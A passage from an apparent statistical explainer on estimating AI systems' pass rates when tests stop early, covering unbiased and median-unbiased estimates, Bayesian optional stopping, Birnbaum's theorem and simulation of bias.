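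With two responders among the 20, the unbiased estimate is 0.2, double the observed rate of 0.1. Both responders must have been in the first ten, because otherwise the trial would have stopped after the first stage. The estimate is the first-stage response rate, 2/10, and the ten non-responders in the second stage don't change it.

### Subtracting the estimated bias

Another approach is to calculate the bias and subtract it, but the bias depends on the unknown p. Robertson and colleagues describe Whitehead's 1986 solution, which subtracts the bias calculated at the corrected estimate itself. The corrected estimate is therefore the success rate at which the average observed pass rate would equal the one obtained. For 2 of 3 in the two-pass test, the corrected estimate is 0.575, because that success rate produces an average observed pass rate of 0.667.

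In 2005, Guo and Liu proposed a shortcut that avoids the search by calculating the bias at the observed rate, as if it were the true rate. For an observed rate of 0.667, the bias of the two-pass test would be 0.084, and subtracting this gives 0.583. Both versions leave some bias. At p = 0.5, either one reduces it from 0.092 to about 0.04.

A median-unbiased estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. To find one, the analyst first ranks the possible results. Reaching the threshold sooner ranks higher, so 2 of 2 is the best result and 0 of 5 is the worst. The estimate is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of one half.

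With only a few possible results, it matters whether "at least as good" includes the observed result. Inao and Yokota calculate the estimate both ways and take the midpoint. For 2 of 3, the results at least as good are 2 of 2 and 2 of 3, and their combined probability is one half at p = 0.5. The only better result is 2 of 2, which has probability one half at p = 0.707, so the midpoint is 0.604. For 2 of 2 there is no better result, so they set the upper value to 1, and the midpoint is 0.854.

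| Result | Observed pass rate | Path count | Guo and Liu | Median-unbiased (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.854 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.443 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.318 | 0.350 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.164 | 0.222 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 |

At p = 0.5, the midpoint estimate is too high in exactly half of all tests and too low in the other half. At p = 0.2, it is too high in 67% of tests, because six possible results are too few to give an even split at every value of p.

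All of these calculations depend on the stopping rule. Path counting requires only the part of the rule that determines which orders of passes and failures could have led to the result, so 2 passes in 3 attempts gives 1/2 with or without the cap. Subtracting the bias requires the whole rule, including what would have happened if the results had been different. Robertson and colleagues note that median-unbiased estimates also exist for some trials whose investigators changed the plan partway through, where the usual unbiased estimates are unavailable.

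### Is an unbiased estimate worth having?

Unbiasedness can lead to absurd estimates. When testing stops at the first pass, let f(n) be the estimate if that pass comes on attempt n. For f to be unbiased, its average must equal p:

p f(1) + p(1 − p) f(2) + p(1 − p)² f(3) + … = p

Dividing by p leaves a power series in 1 − p that must equal 1 for every p, so f(1) = 1 and every other value of f is zero. The unbiased estimate is therefore 100% if the first attempt passed and 0% otherwise. One pass in two attempts and one pass in 500 both give 0%, even though a single pass proves that the rate is not zero.

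A biased estimate can be much closer to the truth than the unbiased one. Adding one imaginary failure to the record gives the estimate 1/(n + 1). Its root-mean-square error is 0.16 at p = 0.1, compared with 0.30 for the unbiased estimate, and 0.17 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.50. It does worse than the unbiased estimate at p = 0.9 because it cannot exceed 1/2.

In the two-pass test the differences are smaller, but removing the bias still has a price:

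| Estimate | Bias at p = 0.2 | Bias at 0.5 | Bias at 0.8 | Typical error at p = 0.2 | Typical error at 0.5 | Typical error at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | +0.036 | +0.092 | +0.059 | 0.251 | 0.304 | 0.207 |
| Path count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.272 |
| Guo and Liu | +0.002 | +0.038 | +0.028 | 0.230 | 0.309 | 0.239 |
| Median-unbiased (midpoint) | +0.047 | +0.028 | −0.057 | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.167 |

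The path count is more accurate than the observed pass rate for a weak system and less accurate for a strong one. At p = 0.8, 90% of tests end at 2 of 2 or 2 of 3. The observed pass rates for these results are 1 and 0.667, while the path counts are 1 and 0.5, so the path count, though unbiased, varies more from one test to the next.

The midpoint estimate has the smallest typical error in all three cases, largely because it never reports 0% or 100%. That advantage matters most in very short tests. Inao and Yokota compared the observed rate, Guo and Liu's correction and the median-unbiased estimate in 10,000 simulated cancer trials per setting, with a stop for futility as well as success. Guo and Liu's correction tended to have both the smallest bias and the smallest typical error. (Posterior means, which start from a prior, also pull extreme results towards the middle.)

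Reducing bias can also reduce the error. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* considers laboratories that pool several samples, test each pool once, and estimate the share of individuals infected from the results. The calculation involves taking a root, which biases the usual estimate even when the number of pools is fixed. With ten pools and an infection rate of 0.1, an adjustment that reduces the bias also cuts the mean squared error to a fifth of its original value. No exactly unbiased estimate exists under any plan that caps the number of pools, because the average of an estimate is then a polynomial in the pool's chance of testing positive, and a root is not a polynomial.

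Bibbona and Rubba also found mixed results in 10,000 simulated random walks, each of which stopped on reaching a boundary. In one setting, where the true probability of a step towards the boundary was 0.4, the unbiased estimate had a mean squared error of 0.0063, compared with 0.0078 for the ordinary estimate. With a probability of 0.7, the unbiased estimate had the slightly larger error, 0.017 compared with 0.016. They recommend choosing the method case by case.

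An estimate that is unbiased over all tests can still be biased among the successful ones. When a test needs two passes and is capped at five attempts, the path-count estimate averages 0.577 among successful tests at p = 0.5 and 0.449 at p = 0.2. No estimate based on the totals of the successful tests can be unbiased among them at every p. The probability of success is p²(1 + 2q + 3q² + 4q³), where q = 1 − p. For an unbiased estimate, the contributions from the successful results would have to sum to p times this probability. That product contains a term in p²q⁴, but the four possible successful results give terms only up to p²q³. Without the cap, the series never ends, every test eventually succeeds, and Haldane's estimate is unbiased.

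### What to report

The choice of method can change a published result considerably. Robertson and colleagues calculate an ordinary estimate of 0.137 for the difference in relief rates in the MUSEC trial of cannabis extract. The three adjustments for overall bias that use the whole trial give 0.128, 0.133 and 0.134. Two adjustments for bias conditional on the trial continuing past its interim analysis give 0.172 and 0.191. An investigator who chose the method after seeing the data could pick the most favorable estimate.

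Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend naming one adjusted estimate as primary before the trial begins and reporting it beside the ordinary estimate, with any others as sensitivity analyses. They advise simulating the candidates over a range of plausible true effects, since the size of the bias depends on the design. The investigators in TAO, a trial of the drug otamixaban for acute coronary syndromes, did this and chose a median-unbiased estimate. In their simulations, it was consistently less biased than the ordinary estimate and had a similar mean squared error.

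The best balance between bias and precision also depends on what the estimate is for. An early trial that will determine the size of a later one may need precision more than freedom from bias, while Robertson and colleagues consider an unbiased estimate key in a final trial that will guide treatment. Where no adjustment exists, they suggest reporting how large the bias could plausibly be. The US Food and Drug Administration asks investigators to use adjusted estimates when they are available. But Robertson and colleagues cite a review of trials in leading medical journals in which only 3 of the 46 that stopped early disclosed any correction.

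An AI evaluator who reports the passes, the attempts and the stopping rule gives readers something at least as useful as a corrected rate, because they can calculate any of these estimates from that information. If the rule is too complicated to correct for by counting the possible orders of passes and failures, simulation can supply a correction.

### Attempts per success

When a test stops at the r-th pass, dividing the number of attempts by r gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p, the expected number of attempts per success. This is because the test takes r/p attempts on average. For example, a test that reaches its threshold of two passes on the third attempt gives an estimate of 1.5 attempts per success. The method works even with a threshold of one, where the only unbiased estimate of p itself is almost useless.

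The estimates of p and of attempts per success are both unbiased, but they are not reciprocals of each other, because the average of a reciprocal differs from the reciprocal of the average. For two passes in three attempts, Haldane's estimate of p is 1/2, whose reciprocal is two attempts per success, while the unbiased estimate of attempts per success is 1.5.

The estimate n/r also has the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimate of 1/p. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) gives the statistical information in such a test as r/(p²(1 − p)), which means that any unbiased estimate of 1/p has a variance of at least (1 − p)/(rp²). This is the variance of n/r. Its standard deviation is therefore at most 1/√r of the true value, or about 32% with ten passes and 10% with 100.

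A fixed number of attempts cannot provide an unbiased estimate of 1/p. Lengyel cites Kolmogorov's proof that n attempts allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less, and 1/p is not a polynomial. *Some Further Aspects of Sequential Estimation of 1/p*, by Sinha and Bhattacharyya, cites a result from Gupta's *Unbiased estimate for 1/p* (1967) that an unbiased estimate also requires a test with no upper limit on its length. As p approaches zero, 1/p grows without bound, but a capped test has finitely many possible results and so a largest possible estimate.

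This matters for measures of cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article about testing AI models on hacking tasks, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. In one task, which required exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but runs cost $3.81 on average, so the cost per success was just $224. A second task had a higher success rate, 4.16%, but cost $965 per success.

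If the evaluator fixes the number of runs, a test may produce no successes, and the cost per success then can't be calculated. At a success rate of 1.7%, this happens in 18% of tests with 100 runs. Continuing until a set number of successes avoids the problem, and dividing the total cost by that number gives an unbiased estimate of the expected cost per success. The estimate remains unbiased even if successful runs are cheaper than failed ones. They were cheaper in Irregular's tests because a run ends when the model reaches the goal but may otherwise continue to the limit.

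If a model succeeds on 1.7% of runs and each run costs $3.81, waiting for ten successes takes 588 runs on average and costs about $2,240, and the estimate would still typically be off by about 30%. A cap on spending is therefore sensible, though it brings back some bias. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up on a task the model never solves, since failure after $10,000 of computing means something different from failure after $2.

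The measure also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next attempt harder. Sinha and Bhattacharyya study attempts whose chance of passing depends on the previous result. In their model, if the chance is 0.5 at first and after a pass, but 0.25 after a failure, two passes take six attempts on average instead of four. Irregular therefore recommends its measure for attackers who can easily retry against many targets, but not for operations where one failure could alert defenders and close off the route.

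## Whether a Bayesian may ignore the stopping rule

To correct an estimate for early stopping, an evaluator has to know at least part of the stopping rule. A Bayesian usually doesn't need to know it. Given the same prior, the posterior after two passes in three attempts is the same whether the evaluator planned three attempts, planned to stop at the second pass or ran out of time. The UK AI Security Institute relies on this when it ends tests early. But the same early stopping biases the observed pass rate, and statisticians have argued since the 1950s about whether the Bayesian answer avoids this problem or only makes it harder to see.

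### Why the rule cancels

The probability of the record pass-fail-pass depends on the system, which has to produce those results, and on the evaluator, who has to continue twice and then stop. Suppose the evaluator continues with probability a after the first result and b after the second, and stops with probability c after the third. The record then has probability:

p × a × (1 − p) × b × p × c = abc × p²(1 − p)

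In the two-pass test, a, b and c all equal 1. If the evaluator instead tosses a coin after every attempt to decide whether to stop, each is 1/2 and their product is 1/8. Neither product depends on p, because the evaluator decides using only the recorded results or a coin unrelated to the system.

The same holds for any record with s passes and f failures. The stopping rule affects only the constant in front of pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, whether the evaluator reports the full sequence or just the totals. Rescaling the posterior to total one removes this constant, so the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule.

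The argument assumes that attempts are independent and that p does not change. It also assumes that the evaluator's decisions to continue depend only on recorded results and chance events unrelated to p, and that the prior is the same under every stopping rule. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace the general idea that conclusions should not depend on the stopping rule to the statistician George Barnard's work in 1947 and 1949.

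With a uniform prior, the posterior mean after s passes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). For the two-pass test, this is 3/4 after passing 2 of 2, 3/5 after 2 of 3, 1/2 after 2 of 4, 3/7 after 2 of 5, 2/7 after 1 of 5 and 1/7 after 0 of 5.

In *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, Lindsey (1997) disputes the first step. Lindsey argues that some designs have the same likelihood in the final report but different underlying likelihood functions, because a valid likelihood must contain at least the information needed to carry out the experiment. A tester who may stop at any time has to know each result as it arrives, while one with a fixed plan could wait for the total. However, if attempts are independent and p is constant, the likelihood of the full sequence pass-fail-pass is still p²(1 − p).

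### The likelihood principle

The likelihood principle is the claim that two records with proportional likelihoods support the same conclusions about p. The statistician Leonard Savage defended it in a 1959 lecture printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). His example is a biologist who sees six red-eyed flies among 100. The likelihood is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)⁹⁴ whether the biologist planned to examine 100 flies or to stop at the sixth red-eyed fly.

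An unbiased estimate would be 6/100 under the first plan and 5/99 under the second. Savage had helped develop the theory of unbiased estimates for tests that stop early, but by 1959 he believed such ideas had to be "abandoned or seriously modified".

Significance tests also depend on the plan. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) made a standard example of a coin that lands heads nine times and tails three times. The p-value for testing whether the coin is fair, against the alternative that it favors heads, is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favorable to heads.

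If a coin lands heads nine times in 12 tosses, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favorable to heads. If the plan was to toss 12 times, this is the probability of nine or more heads, which is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 0.073. If the plan was to toss until the third tail, it is the probability that the third tail takes 12 or more tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, so the p-value is (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048, or 0.033. By the usual standard of 0.05, the evidence against a fair coin is significant under the second plan but not the first. The likelihoods are 220p⁹(1 − p)³ and 55p⁹(1 − p)³, where p is the probability of heads. They differ only by a constant factor, so under either plan a Bayesian with a uniform prior gets a posterior probability of 0.046 that the coin doesn't favor heads.

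Different stopping rules can give the same p-value. Tossing until the ninth head also gives 0.073, because the ninth head comes by the twelfth toss if and only if the first 12 tosses contain at least nine heads.

### Birnbaum's theorem

People who do not use priors may see no reason to accept the likelihood principle. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that many of them do accept. Peña and Berger (2017) set out the proof in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*. It works for any two experiments with proportional likelihoods. The two plans that each gave two passes in three attempts will serve as an example.

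Suppose an evaluator flips a fair coin to choose the testing plan. If it lands heads, they make exactly three attempts; otherwise, they test until the second pass. According to the conditionality principle, the evaluator should draw the same conclusion as if the selected plan had been the only one.

The sufficiency principle concerns different results of one experiment. In the coin-toss experiment, "heads, then two of three" has probability 1.5p²(1 − p), and "tails, then two of three" has probability p²(1 − p). The ratio is 3 to 2 at every p, so if one of these results occurred, the chance that it was the first is 60% whatever p is. Learning which one occurred therefore gives no further information about p, and by the sufficiency principle both results support the same conclusion about p.

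Together, these steps imply that the plan makes no difference. Two of three under the fixed plan is equivalent to "heads, then two of three", which is equivalent to "tails, then two of three", which is equivalent to two of three under the stopping rule.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objects that the theorem leaves out a hypothesis. Each principle matches certain pairs of results, but Birnbaum also needs X to match Z whenever X matches Y and Y matches Z. Evans regards this as a substantial extra assumption. He also argues that the theorem depends on a known flaw in conditionality, which makes it "almost vacuous". Peña and Berger reply that if each result of each experiment leads to one conclusion, the extra assumption holds automatically, because two conclusions that equal a third also equal each other. But they agree that conditioning can be a problem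 for frequentists, who judge a method by how it performs over many repetitions. Some experiments can be conditioned in two equally good ways that give different standard errors.

*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) restates the theorem for experiments with finitely many outcomes and checks it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. In their analysis, the dispute is about whether a single procedure should assign conclusions to all experiments, where "equivalent" means that the conclusions are equal. Anyone who accepts this must also accept the chain.

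Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has a different objection. Peña and Berger reconstruct it by separating a method's output from the conclusion a person draws. In the coin example, suppose that a preliminary toss chose between the two plans. A p-value for the whole procedure would be the average of 0.073 and 0.033, or 0.053. Mayo applies sufficiency to this output, which is the same whichever plan was chosen. She then tells the investigator to report the p-value for the plan actually used, 0.073 or 0.033. The likelihood principle doesn't follow from the principles when they are defined this way.

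Peña and Berger accept this reasoning but say that it changes Birnbaum's premise and does not show an error in his proof. In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, Dawid (2014) likewise calls the theorem "logically sound" and says that Mayo misread the conditionality principle. The proof is valid, but frequentists can avoid its conclusion by adopting weaker principles.

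Bayesians don't need the theorem, as noted in another 2014 discussion of Mayo's paper. If a prior is proper, meaning its total probability is one, a form of the likelihood principle follows from the ordinary rules of conditional probability.

### Calibrated and biased at once

The posterior mean is biased in the two-pass test. It averages 0.306 when p = 0.2, 0.534 when p = 0.5 and 0.683 when p = 0.8. The observed pass rate averages 0.592 when p = 0.5. The bias in the posterior mean seems to conflict with the claim that early stopping is harmless.

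The answer depends on whether the average is over many systems or over repeated tests of one. Suppose an evaluator tests many systems whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes. The table compares their expected results with those of a single system with p = 0.5.

| Result | Posterior mean | Out of 30 tests, p spread evenly | Out of 32 tests, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
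| 2 of 2 | 0.750 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.600 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.429 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.286 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.143 | 5 | 1 |

The systems that score 2 of 2 in the third column have different success rates, but those rates average exactly 0.75. The systems that score 2 of 3 average 0.6, and so on down the table. The posterior means are therefore calibrated, meaning that among the systems given a particular estimate, the average success rate equals that estimate.

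An evaluator with the right prior can look only at tests that reached the threshold without being misled. When success rates are spread evenly, two-thirds of tests reach two passes. The systems in those tests have an average success rate of 0.643, and their posterior means also average 0.643, while their observed pass rates average 0.782.

A calibrated posterior can still overestimate the success rate of a particular weak system. If p = 0.2, the posterior mean averages 0.54 among the tests that reach two passes. Across all systems, these overestimates balance the underestimates for strong systems that also reach two passes.

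An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated tests of one system, whatever its success rate, which is useful to someone who will average many results from that system or has no idea which success rates are common. A calibrated posterior suits a reader who has one result and a realistic prior for the system's success rate, because it is right on average over the systems that could have produced that result.

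Outside trivial cases, no estimate can be both unbiased and a posterior mean. Let T be an estimate of the success rate p, and take averages over both the systems in the prior and their results. If T is unbiased, the average of T × p equals the average of p². If T is a posterior mean, the average of T × p equals the average of T². If both hold, the average of (T − p)² is zero, so T must equal p every time. The posterior mean is therefore biased even without early stopping. At p = 0.2, it averages 0.286 after five fixed attempts, which is not much closer to 0.2 than its average of 0.306 in the two-pass test.

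### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

An unscrupulous evaluator who can test indefinitely might continue until the posterior is favorable. The British statistician Peter Armitage pressed Savage on this kind of problem in the discussion after the 1959 lecture. Significance tests certainly have this problem. Someone who repeats a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points rejects a true hypothesis about 19% of the time, and someone who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually reject it.

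Consider an evaluator who thinks p is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and wants to show that it is 0.6. Each pass multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The evaluator will stop only when the odds reach 10 to 1, which takes six more passes than failures. If p is really 0.4, the chance of ever getting six passes ahead is (0.4/0.6)⁶, or 8.8%, and in the other 91% of cases the test never stops.

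In 1963 Kerridge proved a general limit on how often a stopping rule can produce misleading odds. Suppose the prior odds are equal and testing stops once the odds favor the false hypothesis by at least 10 to 1. Every sequence of results that ends this way is at least ten times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one, so the total probability of stopping is also at least ten times as large under the false hypothesis. No probability can exceed one, so the chance of stopping under the true hypothesis is at most one in ten. The limit applies to every stopping rule. For misleading odds of 20 to 1, it is 5%.

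A Bayesian with a proper prior can't choose a stopping rule that will, on average, raise the probability they give a hypothesis. Before the test, the average of the posterior probabilities it might produce, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior probability. Someone who now gives a hypothesis a 50% probability can therefore have at most a 56% chance (0.5/0.9) of ever reaching 90%. Improper priors, whose total is infinite, can break this rule.

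The limit on misleading odds also requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. If p is actually 0.5, passes and failures are equally likely, but passes will eventually lead by six, and the odds will then favor 0.6 by more than 10 to 1. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated a similar case in *Optional stopping* (2014), comparing a small positive effect with an equally small negative one when the true effect was zero. When he stopped as soon as the odds favored the positive effect by 10 to 1, or after 80 observations, those odds were twice as likely as equally strong odds for the negative effect. Rouder replies that neither hypothesis was close enough to the truth for the odds to mean anything, whatever the stopping rule.

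A continuous prior can have the same weakness at a single point. The uniform prior gives no probability to p being exactly 0.5. An evaluator who uses it and tests until the 95% credible interval excludes 0.5 will eventually succeed, even if p is exactly 0.5. Someone who thinks p might be exactly 0.5 should give that value some prior probability of its own. If that prior probability is one half and p is in fact 0.5, the chance that the value's posterior probability ever falls to 1/21 is at most 5%.

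A stopping rule that is certain to end the test doesn't change the posterior, though it can look suspicious because the evaluator seems to have guaranteed the result. *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026) explains that if a test would eventually stop whatever the value of the unknown quantity, the fact that it stopped is no evidence about that value. But the stopping rule does change how often test statistics take extreme values, so frequentist calculations have to allow for it.

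### When the prior is wrong

Whether posteriors are calibrated depends on the prior, and early stopping can increase the error from a wrong prior. Suppose an evaluator uses the uniform prior, but weak systems are more common than strong ones, with a density of 2(1 − p) and an average success rate of 1/3. The correct posterior mean after s passes and f failures is then (s + 1)/(s + f + 3). After 2 passes in 2 attempts, this is 0.6, but the evaluator reports 0.75.

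Averaged over all the systems, the evaluator's estimates from the two-pass test are too high by 0.063. With five fixed attempts, the excess would be 0.048. Part of the difference arises because the two-pass test uses fewer attempts, 4.1 on average, but even four fixed attempts would give an excess of only 0.056. Among tests with at least two passes, the excess is 0.104 under the stopping rule and 0.071 with five fixed attempts. Good results end a test early, so the most favorable reports have the least data to correct the prior.

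Psychologists have had a similar debate about Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. In Rouder's example, he asks 1,000 coins to land tails, and 527 do. This result is about 4.3 times as probable if his request raises the chance of tails to 0.525 as it is if the coins are fair. Someone who began with even odds would end with odds of about 4.3 to 1 that the request had this effect. A skeptic who began at a million to one against would still be at about 235,000 to one against.

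Rouder tested whether such odds are accurate when researchers stop early. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. Among the experiments whose posterior odds favored no effect by about 3.5 to 1, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

Rouder then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. About 58% reached 10 to 1. Posterior odds near that level became much more common, but the proportion of true and false hypotheses at each level still matched the odds. They also matched when he stopped experiments as soon as a p-value fell below 0.05, although this raised the significance test's false positive rate from 5% to 11.5%. He concluded that optional stopping, the practice of looking at the results to decide whether to continue,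 is no problem for Bayesians.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept these simulations but question their relevance to the priors that psychologists use. In Rouder's simulations with a range of possible effects, the computer draws the true effect from the same prior that the analyst uses. De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the effect at a plausible value and analyzed the results with a standard default prior. In their example, wheat grows to 1 meter on average with an old fertilizer and to 1.3 meters with a new one.

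With ten observations from each hypothesis, the stated odds were only somewhat wrong. They were much less accurate when sampling could stop at odds of 10 to 1, and experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence on average. Other plausible effects gave similar results.

The default prior may not describe anything a researcher believes. In the same units, it gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a new fertilizer adds 6 meters or more to the average height of a crop. De Heide and Grünwald also describe a bet on an unknown success rate, p. The bettor wins 11 cents if p is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, loses a dollar if p is between 0.49 and 0.51, and otherwise breaks even. The bet is favorable under a popular default prior for pass-fail data, but when they asked several Bayesians who use that prior whether they would take it, most refused.

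The two sets of simulations are consistent. Rouder shows that early stopping does no harm if the prior accurately describes the cases under study, and de Heide and Grünwald show that priors chosen for convenience often don't. An evaluator who has tested many similar systems may have good reason to trust a prior, but one who chose the uniform prior only because it is simple has much less protection against the effects of early stopping, especially in a test that can end after two attempts.

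### Priors that depend on the stopping rule

The prior in de Heide and Grünwald's bet is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the statistical information a test is expected to give about p. Jeffreys chose it so that the answer would not depend on whether the analyst works with p or with another scale, such as attempts per success. But the expected information, and so the prior, depends on the stopping rule, because the rule affects how long the test will last.

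For a fixed number of attempts, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). For a test that stops at the r-th pass, it is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which gives more weight to small values of p because the test would run longer when p is small. After two passes in three attempts, the posterior mean is 2.5/4, or 0.625, under the fixed plan and 2/3.5, or 0.571, under the stopping rule. The second prior is improper because its integral near p = 0 is infinite.

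Capping the number of attempts makes the Jeffreys prior proper again, but the prior still depends on the stopping rule. For any stopping rule, it is proportional to the Jeffreys prior for a fixed number of attempts multiplied by the square root of the expected number of attempts. The two-pass test takes about five attempts when p is near 0 and about two when p is near 1, so its Jeffreys prior gives the low end about 1.6 times as much weight as the high end.

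An evaluator who uses Jeffreys priors can't ignore the stopping rule, because the rule determines the prior. If the plan changes partway through, it is unclear which prior applies. De Heide and Grünwald suggest treating such priors as tools with a limited range of use. In their view, the prior for a fixed number of attempts is acceptable for comparing hypotheses when the number of attempts is fixed, but not under more complicated stopping rules.

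### The case for error rates

Mayo rejects the likelihood principle mainly because she holds that sound inference requires control of error probabilities, the rates at which a procedure would lead to mistaken conclusions. These rates depend on results that could have occurred but didn't, so they also depend on the stopping rule. This reason for rejecting the principle doesn't depend on the details of Birnbaum's proof.

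For example, suppose an evaluator approves a system if its posterior mean is at least 0.6. With five fixed attempts and a uniform prior, approval requires at least four passes, which a system with p = 0.5 achieves 19% of the time. In the two-pass test, 2 of 2 and 2 of 3 both meet the threshold, and the same system is approved 50% of the time. The formula for the posterior is the same in both tests, but the stopping rule more than doubles the rate of mistaken approvals.

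A Bayesian can answer that the posteriors already reflect the difference in evidence. If success rates are spread evenly, the systems approved by the two-pass test have an average success rate of 0.70, which is also the average of their posterior means, while those approved after five attempts average 0.79. The evaluator who dislikes the 50% error rate should demand a higher posterior mean or choose a longer test. Both are decisions about how to design the test, and neither requires interpreting its results differently.

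This answer will satisfy someone who trusts the prior. A regulator who has to limit mistaken approvals for every possible system, including those from developers who have learned to exploit the test, has reason to want the error rate too. Some methods provide both a Bayesian answer and a guarantee on the error rate. When the null hypothesis is a single value, such as p = 0.5, the limit on misleading Bayes factors is also a frequentist guarantee that holds under every stopping rule. De Heide and Grünwald warn that this guarantee usually fails when the null hypothesis covers a range of values.

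### When the rule does carry information

The evaluator's decisions can be left out of the posterior only if their probabilities do not depend on p once the recorded results are known. Statisticians call a stopping rule with this property noninformative. Gandenberger (2017) stresses in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* that a rule can be noninformative even if it stops only after good results. The two-pass test is an example, because the record shows why it ended.

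A stopping rule is informative when the evaluator acts on evidence left out of the record. Suppose an evaluator first makes one unreported attempt, then plans three recorded attempts if it passed and five if it failed. A reader who knows this procedure can infer the hidden result from the length of the test. If the record contains two passes in three attempts, the likelihood is p × p²(1 − p), and the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.667 instead of 0.6. If it contains two passes in five, the hidden attempt failed, and the posterior mean is 0.375 instead of 0.429.

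The evaluator learns nothing new from the stopping rule, because she already knows the hidden result. Gandenberger makes the same point with a drug trial whose experimenter may have undisclosed data. The experimenter's stopping rule can be noninformative for her but informative for an outsider who has read the same report. Evidence other than attempts can also be hidden. An evaluator might stop after reading a system's working and deciding that it clearly understands the task, and a report with only passes and failures would omit that judgment.

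The choice of rule can also reveal what the evaluator believed beforehand. The earlier reader, who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 before seeing any results, puts the probability of 0.5 at 0.61 after pass-fail-pass. Suppose the evaluator knows the system well and chooses the two-pass test 80% of the time when the rate is 0.9, but only 40% of the time when it is 0.5. The choice of test then doubles the odds in favor of 0.9, and the probability of 0.5 falls to 0.44.

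In the formal analysis by Hendriksen and colleagues, the reader may be uncertain which stopping rule the experimenter is using, as long as the reader's prior treats the rule and the hypothesis as independent. An evaluator meets this condition if she picks a cap to fit the budget, but generally not if she picks a low cap because she expects the system to fail. The exception is when the reader already has the information behind her expectation.

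If the success rate p changes during the test, as when a student learns from practice, the totals may no longer be enough. The stopping rule can still cancel, but only if the analyst keeps the order of the answers and allows p to change over time. If evaluators withhold whole tests because of their results, the analyst also has to account for how the reported tests were selected.

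## Using simulation to recover the success rate

The corrections described so far require the probability of every way a test can end. The two-pass test has six endings, but a test that stops after three passes in a row or after 20 attempts can produce more than 260,000 sequences. In clinical trials, each extra interim analysis adds an integral to the exact formulas that Berckmoes and colleagues derive for a trial's length and bias.

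Simulation avoids these calculations. For each attempt, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1, counts a pass if the number is below p, and applies the stopping rule. Repeating this simulated test thousands of times at a chosen p shows which records the test produces and how often. Robertson and colleagues note that essentially the same procedure works for many stopping rules, including complex ones.

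*Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial* (2018) describes a simple way to write a stopping rule as a table that gives the probability of continuing for each combination of passes and attempts. For the two-pass test, this probability is 1 while there are fewer than two passes and fewer than five attempts, and 0 otherwise. For a streak rule, the table must also include the length of the current streak. When the table is small, a program can use it to calculate every probability exactly, which is better than simulation because the result has no random error.

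### Mapping the bias of an estimate

An evaluator can measure the bias of an estimate before testing anything:

1. Choose a grid of success rates, such as 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95.
2. At each value of p, simulate the whole test many times, including the stopping rule.
3. Calculate the estimate from each simulated record.
4. Average the estimates and subtract p to get the bias at that value. For the conditional bias, average only the tests that ended in a given way.

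For a test that stops at three passes in a row or after six attempts, the observed pass rate has a bias of +0.005 when the true success rate p is 0.2, +0.039 when p is 0.5 and +0.049 when p is 0.8. The bias is small for a weak system because it rarely passes three times in a row, so nearly all of its tests run to six attempts. Drug regulators want a similar comparison for adaptive trials, and the draft guideline calls for a simulation report that covers a grid of scenarios, according to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*.

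A bias estimated by simulation has a random error equal to the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the square root of the number of repetitions. With 1,000 repetitions of the streak test at p = 0.2, this error is about 0.006, slightly larger than the bias. With 100,000 repetitions it is 0.0006. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal. Of these, 93 did not mention this random error, and only four gave any reason for their number of repetitions.

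Programming mistakes can do more damage than noise. The same review cites a study in which correcting one line of code completely changed the results, and it recommends including a method whose properties are already known. For a test with a threshold, the path-count estimate is a good choice because its average should equal p at every grid point.

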